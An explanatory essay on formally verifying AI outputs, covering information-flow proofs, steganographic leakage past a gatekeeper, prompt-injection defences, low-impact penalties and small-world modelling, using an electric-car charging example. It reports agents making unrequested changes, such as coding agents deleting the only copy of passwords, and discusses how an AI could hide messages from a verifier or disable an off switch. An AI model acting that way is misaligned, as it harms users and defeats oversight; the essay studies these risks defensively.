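Suppose an AI system chooses s, the power in MW that the charging fleet draws, and a sensor measures c, the number of cars still plugged in. Two programs set the chargers to s but show different things on a screen in the depot.

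| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the screen | Show c | Show "busy" if s is above 3, otherwise "quiet" |
| Run 1: s = 2, c = 450 | 450 | quiet |
| Run 2: s = 3.5, c = 450 | 450 | busy |

In program A, the AI system does not interfere with anyone who sees only the screen, but in program B it does, even though B never copies s to the screen.

The second run alone could not show this, because a program that always showed "busy" would have produced the same result without any interference. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) contrast this with a rule against writing to the network after reading a file, which a single run can violate. They call a property that depends on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. According to *Hypercontracts* (2021), two runs are enough to refute noninterference.

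Noninterference must hold for every possible sequence of commands, but engineers can prove it by checking one step at a time. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which requires three conditions. First, if two states look the same to an observer, the observer's actions must produce the same output in both. Second, any action taken in two such states must lead to states that also look the same to the observer. Third, an action by a party barred from influencing the observer must not change how the state looks to the observer.

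A proof that the load never exceeds 10 MW carries over from an over-approximate model to the real power line, but a proof about influence might not, because influence is defined by comparing runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret breaks this rule, even though the first system allows all of its behaviours.

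The charging engineers could make the same mistake. Suppose they model the neighbours' load as anything from 5 to 7 MW, whatever the schedule. The schedule then has no effect on which loads are possible in the model, but the real neighbours might draw 5 MW under one schedule and 7 MW under another. A stricter rule requires the load to be identical in any two runs that differ only in the schedule. The model breaks this rule, so the engineers could not use it to prove that the schedule has no influence.

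### Influence that returns through the environment

Noninterference also has a causal meaning. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove that one party interferes with another exactly when the first party's inputs can have a causal effect on what the second observes, with all other inputs held fixed. If a correct causal diagram has no path from the AI system's choices to an observer, the system cannot interfere with that observer. Noninterference can also hold when there are paths, because their effects can cancel out. Unlike the methods that remove an AI system's incentive to influence people, noninterference also rules out influence that doesn't benefit the system.

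Holding the other inputs fixed can hide an omitted path. Program A passes the test because both runs have 450 cars plugged in. But suppose staff unplug each car as soon as it is full. The cars fill sooner at 3.5 MW, so perhaps only 300 are still plugged in by 4 am, compared with 450 at 2 MW. Anyone watching the screen can see the effect of the AI system's choice. The proof about program A is still correct, but the program and the depot together do not have the property.

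Tschantz and colleagues describe the same pattern in online advertising. Google might pass a sensitive fact about a visitor to an advertiser without ever using that fact itself to choose advertisements. If the advertiser changes its instructions to Google in response, the visitor sees different advertisements. Google would satisfy noninterference on its own but not in combination with the advertiser.

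To prove noninterference for the whole arrangement, engineers would need a model of the advertiser or the depot staff, and that model could also leave things out. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no method based only on a system's inputs and outputs can reliably detect interference, because a system that ignores its inputs could have happened to produce the same outputs. Such a method can't reliably establish the absence of interference either.

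Randomised experiments can still provide strong statistical evidence. In a study that Tschantz and colleagues discuss, researchers created profiles of imaginary web users and compared the advertisements each received. A profile that appeared to belong to a gay man received many more advertisements for nursing schools. As with randomised charging schedules, the researchers did not have to guess the connection in advance. However, failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

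### Allowing a measured exception

An AI system that satisfied noninterference towards everyone would be useless, since people could delete all its outputs without noticing any difference. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the example of a password checker, which reveals information about the password even when it rejects a guess, because the user learns that the guess was wrong.

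**Declassification** is the deliberate release of information that a rule would otherwise keep secret. Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that covers only one of these can be easy to defeat. For example, a shop might release at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, four purchases reveal all 16 digits.

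For AI outputs, the main concern is influence rather than secrecy. The AI system is the untrusted party, and the rule protects the people and machines that act on its outputs. Security researchers call this kind of protection integrity. Its counterpart to declassification is **endorsement**, the deliberate acceptance of something from an untrusted source, as when a verifier approves a charging schedule.

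Rushby's report shows how to express such an arrangement formally. His main example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. Information may pass from the unencrypted side to the network only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for message headers, which the network has to read. The equivalent rule for the charging fleet is that the AI system may affect the chargers only through the verifier. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this rule, because the AI system does affect the chargers, though indirectly. The revised definition of noninterference allows an AI system's action to affect them only if the verifier acts in between.

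This rule is hard to formalise. Goguen and Meseguer's original method for such cases was incorrect, and Rushby argues that a later theorem by Haigh and Young was incorrect too. He had a computer check his own proof. The rule guarantees only that nothing bypasses the encryption unit or the verifier. Rushby notes that specifying what such components must do is a separate problem. For an AI system's verifier, that specification again relies on the world model, which leaves variables out.

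**Quantitative information flow** measures how much information passes from one part of a system to another. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If an AI system can choose freely among N acceptable answers, its choice conveys at most log₂ N bits, so 1,024 answers allow 10 bits. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique give the corresponding result for secrets, that the capacity of a deterministic channel is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. *Quantification of Integrity*, by Clarkson and Schneider, defines contamination as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, which is the flow that matters here.

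Averages can be misleading. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares programs that take a secret number and produce a public output. The table applies the paper's formulas to a random 32-bit number.

| What the program outputs | Average leak | log₂ of the number of outputs | Chance of guessing the secret first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
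| The last five bits of the secret | 5 bits | 5 | 1 in 134 million |
| The whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise 1 | 4.2 bits | 29 | 1 in 8 |
| The whole secret | 32 bits | 32 | certain |

The program that sometimes reveals the whole secret leaks less on average than the one that reveals the last five bits, but it makes an observer about 17 million times more likely to guess the secret. An AI system could behave similarly, nearly always giving a standard answer and occasionally sending a long message. Counting the possible outputs accounts for these rare messages, so it is the safer measure for a system that designers do not trust.

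Limiting how many bits an AI system can output also limits how well it can search for a harmful answer. Suppose one in a million acceptable answers would cause harm through a variable the model leaves out. If a separate program draws 1,024 acceptable answers at random and the AI system uses 10 bits to pick one, the chance that any of them is harmful is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1 per cent. This bound holds however the AI system chooses, and each extra bit at most doubles it. But limiting bits can't prevent harm that is common among acceptable answers. If half of them are harmful, an answer drawn at random causes harm half the time, even with no input from the AI system.

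### One unique answer, or none

Supporters of Dalrymple's gatekeeper design have proposed restricting the AI system's choice of output to prevent **steganography**, the hiding of messages in something that looks ordinary. The system would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit.

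The charging fleet shows how much room there would otherwise be for hidden messages. Suppose each car needs to charge at 7 kW for eight of the night's 32 quarter-hours. Even with all 500 cars charging at once, the fleet draws only 3.5 MW, so every combination passes the verifier. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose one car's eight quarter-hours, so its schedule can carry 23.3 bits. The whole fleet's schedule can carry about 11,700 bits a night, enough for a page of text.

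Engineers could remove this freedom with a stricter specification. They might require the cheapest schedule and break ties by registration number, so that only one answer is acceptable. If answers differ only in how they are written, a program can convert them to a standard form.

The argument is sound as a limit on the AI system's freedom of choice, but only under some conditions. The limit applies to each question, so a system that can answer or decline one question every night can convey up to 365 bits a year. The timing of an answer can convey more, unless answers go out at a fixed time. A unique answer can also have many proofs, so the verifier should check the proof and then discard it without showing it to anyone.

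The argument does not limit the consequences of the answer. The one acceptable schedule might start all 500 cars at midnight. If the electricity supplier and the neighbours respond as in the earlier example, the line carries 10.5 MW. This overload is the same as if the AI system had chosen the schedule from millions, even though it conveyed at most one bit. Conversely, a schedule could hide thousands of bits in the order in which identical cars charge without affecting the line. Low-impact constraints are a separate attempt to limit the size of an output's effects.

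Requiring uniqueness could even make accidental harm more likely. The obvious way to get a unique answer is to ask for the best one by some measure, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests this is risky if the measure is incomplete. For example, the cheapest charging schedule would concentrate charging in the cheapest hours, while a schedule drawn at random from the acceptable ones would spread it over the night.

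Uniqueness therefore defends well against an AI system that is looking for a harmful answer among many harmless ones, but not when the only correct answer is harmful. The single bit that the system controls by answering or declining can also matter a great deal if declining is dangerous, for example because the fleet has no other schedule and nurses' cars would be empty in the morning.

Most practical problems have many acceptable answers that differ in substance. For these, supporters of the approach have suggested limiting the leak to a small amount, perhaps two bits a day. One way would be to select answers partly at random and prove that the AI system's choices stay close to a neutral distribution. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the gap is zero bits if each is equally likely and 10 bits if the AI system always determines which one is selected. This method requires a way to sample fairly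 from the acceptable answers, which is difficult if only the AI system can find them.

Sceptics reply that reducing the leak to nearly zero could take too much computing time. One informal estimate is that the time grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the leak the designers will tolerate. The sceptics think designers might have to accept a leak of about one bit per sentence. A text of 1,000 sentences would then leak 1,000 bits, so designers could rule out the leak of a gigabyte but not the leak of a short message.

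If the estimate is right, however, this conclusion seems too pessimistic. Reducing the leak from half a bit to a thousandth of a bit per sentence would take only about ten times as long, and 1,000 sentences would then leak one bit in total. This method still could not reduce the leak to exactly zero. The estimate is also only a guess about how the time needed would grow, so it cannot settle whether the conclusion is right.

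Another reply to the worry about steganography is that a hidden message is useful only to a receiver who can read it, so the gatekeeper should be able to detect it too. This is right if the gatekeeper knows everything the receiver does, but not if the AI system and the receiver share a code that the gatekeeper has never seen. An omitted path doesn't need a receiver, since the neighbours can overload the line without decoding anything.

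### Proofs about kernels and AI agents

Information-flow proofs have had their clearest successes inside computers. A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that isolates programs running on the same machine. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that researchers usually verify these kernels with the version of noninterference that allows influence only through approved intermediaries.

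Researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, enforces an information-flow policy. Programs in separate partitions can influence each other only through the channels that the policy permits. The proof does not cover timing channels, which convey information through how long something takes, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

seL4's guarantee is strong protection against an AI system that tries to reach another program's memory. But the proof considers only what other programs on the same machine can observe, so it doesn't cover effects outside the machine. If the AI system sends a charging schedule through a permitted channel, the guarantee remains true no matter what the neighbours do next.

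CaMeL and Fides apply information-flow rules to AI agents, mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page or an email. The software around the agent tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what untrusted data can affect. For instance, it could let an agent summarise an email from a stranger but prevent the email's contents from affecting who receives a payment.

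Information-flow rules can also block legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, the recipient has to come from the email, so the user must approve the recipient or the agent must stop. These systems protect the agent from outsiders' text, but even when they work perfectly, they do not limit how the agent's permitted actions affect the world.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a theorem about the software layer through which an agent acts. The layer offers the agent a fixed list of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof assumes that the AI system may choose any action at any step, so the result does not depend on the system's training, abilities or intentions.

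Engineers first write a simplified model of the layer and prove that every step in it obeys the safety policy, whatever the AI system chooses. They then prove that every step of a detailed model of the software matches a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a corresponding effect. They also prove that obeying the policy in the simplified model implies obeying it in the detailed one. By induction, every sequence of actions obeys the policy.

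Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Their policy lets an agent read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the formal models and proofs, and the verifier Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The guarantee applies to the real system only under an assumption that Moon and Varshney call **effect exclusivity**. Every external effect available to the agent must pass through the verified layer, and an event in the model must represent it. The theorem does not cover flaws in the operating system or hardware, or any direct access to files or networks, and Moon and Varshney recommend additional isolation against these. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the list of actions is. If one approved tool can run any command on the computer, a proof that the agent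 uses only approved tools rules out very little.

Effect exclusivity is an environment assumption that engineers can examine by looking for other ways out of the software, which is much more manageable than listing everything that might happen in the world afterwards. But the theorem covers the moment when an effect leaves the software, not its consequences. If an approved tool submits charging schedules, submitting the schedule that leads to an overload is a permitted action. Moon and Varshney also exclude harms that depend on the meaning of a message, such as deception and manipulation.

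The theorem concerns whether each step complies with a policy, so a single run is enough to reveal a violation. This means it is not a form of noninterference either, and it doesn't limit what an agent can convey by choosing among permitted actions. PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, so the choice of type alone could convey up to two bits per step.

In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, the specification omitted an effect and the proof did not reveal the omission. The researchers gave the language models a specification template with fields for effects such as file reads. One test agent retrieved documents in a way that did not fit the template, and when the language models could see the agent's code, they left the relevant field empty. The safety condition on that field was then automatically true, because the field contained nothing that could violate it. The specification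 passed all three quality checks and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing was monitoring the retrieval.

When the language models did not have access to the code, they used one of the template's fields in place of the missing one, so the condition had something to check. Moon and Varshney also propose a test that rejects any specification with a safety condition on a field that is always empty. A program could run this test because the empty field is in the model. The test would miss any effect for which the template had no field and the language models supplied no substitute.

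## Low-impact constraints

An information-flow rule can limit an AI system to one bit of choice and still let through a charging schedule that overloads the power line. A **low-impact constraint** instead limits how much an output may change the world compared with a **baseline**, such as what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the forbidden harms in advance.

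### From a list of harms to a limit on change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the difficulty of writing such a list. A rule against killing people still allows an AI system to imprison them, and a more powerful system needs more rules. They propose giving the system the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the penalty's weight. They keep u bounded so that success at the task can never make up for an enormous impact.

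Every action moves some atoms, so R has to ignore trivial differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the list of all their values and X is the event that somebody switches the AI system on, one version of the penalty is

R = max<sub>v</sub> |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not X)|

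The quantities that a low-impact constraint tracks, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, need not matter in themselves. The idea is that a system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them, so they stand in for harms that nobody thought of.

Taken literally, this formula is a weak test for moderate changes. Suppose there are 30 independent quantities, each equally likely to be high or low. Each of their roughly one billion combinations then has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI system makes one quantity certain to be high, no combination's probability changes by more than about one in a billion, so R is practically zero. Comparing the quantities one at a time would give a difference of 0.5. The formula is better suited to its original aim of stopping a system from taking over the world than to preventing an overloaded power line. Armstrong and Levinstein mention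 that softer versions could also work.

### A penalty worked out by hand

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) divide the design of any side-effect penalty into two choices, a baseline state b and a measure d(s; b) of how far the actual state s deviates from it. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. It can still discourage unnecessary ones, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

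The simplest measure is unreachability, which is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state. **Relative reachability** instead averages the loss over all N states in the model:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.)

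A robot is on square 1 of a row of four squares, and a box is on square 2. The robot can push the box to the right but can't pull it or climb over it. The robot is always to the left of the box, so there are six possible states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all six.

| | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One push | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
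| Two pushes | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Unreachability gives the robot no reason to stop after one push, because the penalty has already reached its maximum. Relative reachability does.

**Attainable utility preservation** (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the best score the agent could get on goal i if it took action a now, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

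R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are to have the box on square 2, 3 or 4, each counted as a separate goal, and to stand on square 1. Each goal is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it. The first push makes one of the four goals unachievable, for a penalty of 1/4. The second rules out one of the remaining three, for a penalty of 1/3. If the robot gets 1 point for reaching square 3, which takes both pushes, and the penalties are weighted by λ, its total is 1 − 0.58λ. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the total is 0.61 and the robot pushes. With λ = 2, the total is negative, so the robot stays where it is.

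Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. If people are about to switch the agent off, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the off switch would increase its abilities. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing this.

### Baselines that reward the wrong behaviour

The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. The agent has to reach a certain square and can get there equally quickly whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the diner eats, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to stop the diner from eating.

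The **inaction** baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The diner eats in that case too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But in another grid world, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. If the penalty were 2 points per step, an agent that rescued the vase and left it alone would lose 38 points over the next 19 steps, while one that put it back and let it break three steps later would lose only 6. Krakovna and colleagues call undoing the rescue in this way "offsetting".

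The **stepwise inaction** baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The table shows scores for discounted relative reachability, where 0 means the undesired behaviour and 1 means the best possible performance.

| Grid world | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
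|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | 0 | high | high | high |

In the sushi and vase worlds, a penalty with the wrong baseline was much worse than no penalty at all.

Turner and colleagues used five similar grid worlds, which also tested whether the agent would bump into a person, disable its off switch or block a pallet on its way to someone. Only the full version of AUP, with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes, had the best outcome in all five. Changing either the baseline or the penalty made the agent fail at least one test. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, still uses the stepwise baseline.

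One weakness of the stepwise baseline that matters for verified outputs is that it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. The agent therefore has to simulate acting and then doing nothing, and compare that with doing nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues' agents looked nine steps ahead. With 15-minute steps, that is a little over two hours, far too short for an electricity supplier to change its prices. Krakovna and colleagues' version counts all later steps but gives less weight to distant ones.

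The other weakness is that doing nothing may itself be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem when they stopped at dark traffic lights. A car that stays where it is never deviates from the baseline of doing nothing, so it receives no penalty even with an ambulance waiting behind it.

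### Random goals in the Game of Life

These grid worlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for tasks such as removing red cells, but its reward does not penalise damage to the green patterns nearby. The game has billions of states, and damage to one pattern can spread.

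*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with one auxiliary goal unrelated to the task. A neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make this number high. The paper compared the AUP agent with one trained on the same tasks with PPO, a standard training algorithm, without a penalty.

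| Task | Damage to green patterns, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state did less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

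The tests used the same game levels as the training. When the researchers trained agents on more levels, damage tended to rise, but AUP agents still did less damage than PPO agents. If the penalty's weight was too high, the agent stopped moving.

### Plans that leave other agents' options open

AUP and relative reachability protect the agent's own abilities, which are not always the ones that matter. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter people can't. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) therefore proposes rewarding a learning agent partly according to how well others could do in the state it leaves behind. One version gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start, but an agent may still harm some people and help others just enough to make up for it.

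Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, apply the same idea to STRIPS-style planners. They distinguish three things a plan can disturb: facts the goal didn't require it to change, goals other agents could have reached, and the particular plans other agents had for reaching them. They prove that a planner can minimise any of these kinds of disturbance by solving a modified problem that penalises it.

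In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot cross the oil, but the truck can clean up to three squares.

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20 s |
| Blocked goals | not given | 1 of 3 | 38 s |

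Minimising the number of changed facts made the plan tidier but did not help any of the animals. In a problem about painting floor tiles, it reduced the changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Counting changes is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what other agents might want to do. The goal-preserving planner must be given a list of those possible goals, so someone still has to do some of the work that low-impact constraints were meant to avoid.

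*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also relies on possible goals. It rewards an agent for staying able to perform future tasks, without giving it an incentive to interfere with events it did not cause. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the earlier proposals and found that low impact was still hard to define formally.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

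Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which nobody can do for an agent that handles email and files. Recent work on language-model agents uses rougher measures. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool an agent can call by how reversible its effects are. A call that another call can reverse gets a high score, one that the agent can only partly compensate for gets a lower score, and one with effects outside the system gets zero. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) penalizes irreversible tools so heavily that an agent never prefers one irreversible action to a short chain of reversible ones.

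These rules limit external effects but don't distinguish good external actions from bad ones. Every charging schedule that reaches the chargers would get the same score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious baseline but adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed failure, so the method depends on somebody noticing the failures.

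*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often AI agents change things that nobody asked them to change. The researchers gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, they listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs.

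| Model | Goal met | Unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. Task completion rates are therefore a poor guide to side effects.

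Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. Most of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. The right response was to ask for clarification. The scoring automatically counted the goal as met in these ambiguous tasks. Excluding them, the figure is 4.1 per cent.

Coding agents have similar problems. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 tests with harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of four agents deleted the passwords. In a set of paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of tests when the researchers removed only that statement.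 The software around the model also mattered. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of tests, while three more permissive products did so in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent.

Both benchmarks replace a general measure of change with a list of permitted changes. That is practical for a folder or a calendar, where a program can record nearly every change. Qu and colleagues had to monitor both the command line and the agents' internal tools, because any action the monitoring misses is not counted. Neither benchmark measures what happens after a permitted change, such as how a colleague reacts to a correctly forwarded email.

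### Harm relative to doing nothing

A baseline can also be part of a safety specification. Nora Ammann's 2026 update of the thesis for Dalrymple's programme gives, as an example of a specification, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm | output) − P(harm | nothing) ≤ δ

A relative limit is useful when some risk exists anyway. If a seriously ill patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying within a year, no treatment plan could satisfy an absolute limit of 1 per cent. A relative limit would still reject plans that make the patient's chances worse.

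This bound still requires engineers to define harm. For a more general constraint, they could set a ceiling on a deviation measure such as relative reachability, which the verifier would check in the world model. The ceiling must allow the changes the task is meant to produce.

Because the charging model tracks every battery, a low-impact constraint could protect the nurse whose car was nearly empty in the morning, without a separate clause on battery levels. Whether it does depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the AI system doing nothing, no car charges, so leaving the nurse's car nearly empty would not count as a deviation. A better baseline would be the company's old routine, in which each car started charging as soon as somebody plugged it in.

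Nondeterminism makes the comparison harder. Suppose the model says only that the chance of a fault on the line is between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent each night, with or without the schedule. A cautious verifier would assume 0.5 per cent with the schedule and 0.1 per cent without it. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, so a limit of 0.1 points would rule out every schedule, including harmless ones. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that the unknown chance is the same in both cases. But this is an environment assumption that the schedule has no influence on faults, which would be false if the schedule affected them through a path the model omits.

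### Variables the model does not contain

When a verifier computes a penalty from a world model, two schedules with the same predicted effects get the same penalty, whatever else they do. A low-impact constraint therefore covers variables that are in the model but not in the specification, like the nurse's battery. It can cover a variable the model leaves out only if some variable in the model changes with it.

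That quantity also has to change in the model, not just in reality. The charging model holds the neighbours' demand at 6 MW whatever the schedule, so the real rise at midnight adds nothing to the penalty. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their planners, which can protect a vase only if the model can represent whether it is broken. They add that engineers often design planning models without the symbols to represent many side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar consider such gaps inevitable in any model of a complex setting (*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*).

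Supporters of low-impact measures can reply that a large enough set of auxiliary goals will supply the missing connections. Turner and colleagues argue that very different goals depend on many of the same conditions, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to achieve the one people care about. In their grid world, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, and in SafeLife, one was enough to reduce the damage it did.

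The row of squares shows how this could work for a variable the model leaves out. Suppose a box on square 4 blocks a fire door that isn't in the model. The second push still raises the relative reachability penalty from 1/6 to 1/2 because it also removes other options, so the penalty discourages the robot from blocking the door. But if the robot's motor wakes a patient in the next room, walking back and forth without pushing the box still has a penalty of zero, however many auxiliary goals about the robot and the box the engineers add.

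The experiments don't settle how often absent variables resemble the fire door. Each random goal in the grid worlds scored every complete state, including the position of the crate. In SafeLife, the input to the network that produced the auxiliary goal included the green patterns. The agent's model therefore always included the harmed object, and only the specification left it out. A direct test would remove the green patterns from the inputs to both the agent and the network, then check whether the penalty still protected them.

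Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the grid worlds, but this pattern did not hold in SafeLife for agents with four or eight goals. Averaging over many goals can also hide an effect that the model omits. If only one of 1,000 auxiliary goals responds to an omitted path, and that goal changes by 1, the average penalty is 0.001.

Armstrong and Levinstein's original proposal is less exposed to this problem because the AI system estimates R using everything it knows. A capable system might well predict that its schedule will lead to a cheap rate. But people would then have to trust the system's own estimate of its impact, and a separate verifier is meant to make that trust unnecessary.

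A penalty could even shift an AI system's effects onto variables the model leaves out. If the system can reach its target by changing either a modeled variable or an omitted one, only the change to the modeled variable is penalized. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about attributes missing from an objective, except that here the attributes are missing from the penalty.

The model always includes the output itself, and every omitted path starts there, so engineers could limit how far a new schedule departs from the old routine. In the earlier example, moving 3.5 MW of charging led to 1 MW of extra household demand. If the response is proportional, moving only 1 MW would add about 0.3 MW. Such a limit is probably the most dependable low-impact constraint for unknown effects, although it gives up much of the benefit of a better schedule. It also fails when the response doesn't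 depend on the size of the change. For example, the operator could stop watching the line just as readily after a 1 MW change is certified as after a 3.5 MW one.

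## Where to draw the boundary of the world model

A low-impact constraint can protect only what the world model represents, so engineers still have to decide what to put in the model. They can't include everything, because nobody could audit a model that large or find proofs in it. Ideally, they would leave out only what doesn't affect whether an output is safe.

### Savage's small worlds

Decision theorists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage represented a decision as a table with a row for each act, a column for each possible state of the world, and a consequence in every cell. A rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average value of its consequences weighted by the probabilities of the states. A complete table would cover everything the person cares about. Savage called this the grand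 world, and he called a coarser table that someone could write down a **small world**.

*Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) explains that Savage accepted small worlds if they kept two properties of the full table. The choice of act must not change the probabilities of the states, and the value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs. A decision about health insurance can easily violate both. If the states are "good health" and "poor health", buying insurance may lead people to take less care of themselves, which makes poor health more likely. Money may also be worth more to people who are ill and have to pay for help. Restoring both properties would require listing everything that connects insurance, income and health, which Bradley thinks people can rarely do.

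Savage himself called it "utterly ridiculous" to expect anyone to choose a policy for their whole life in this way. He also had no practical test for whether a small world would give the right answer. He thought a bad small world was unlikely to mislead anybody, but he saw the lack of a test as a reason for caution.

The philosopher James Joyce later proposed that choosing in a small world is rational only if the person has good reason to think they would make the same choice in the grand world. One way to ensure that the choices match is to average each act's value over the missing details, using the probabilities those details would have if the person chose that act. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) uses causal models to adapt an older theory that Joyce had criticised for not applying to small worlds.

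Suppose the care company can either charge its cars at midnight or spread the charging over the night, and an overload would cost 5,000 euros.

| | Midnight | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | €400 | €500 |
| True chance of an overload | 6% | 1% |
| Bill plus expected overload cost | €700 | €550 |
| The same sum, using a 1% chance for both | €450 | €550 |

A model can leave out the supplier, the cheap rate and the neighbours and still give the right answer, as long as it has the right chance of an overload for each schedule. If the engineers instead apply a 1 per cent chance from old records to both schedules, they wrongly assume that the omitted details do not depend on the schedule, and they will choose midnight.

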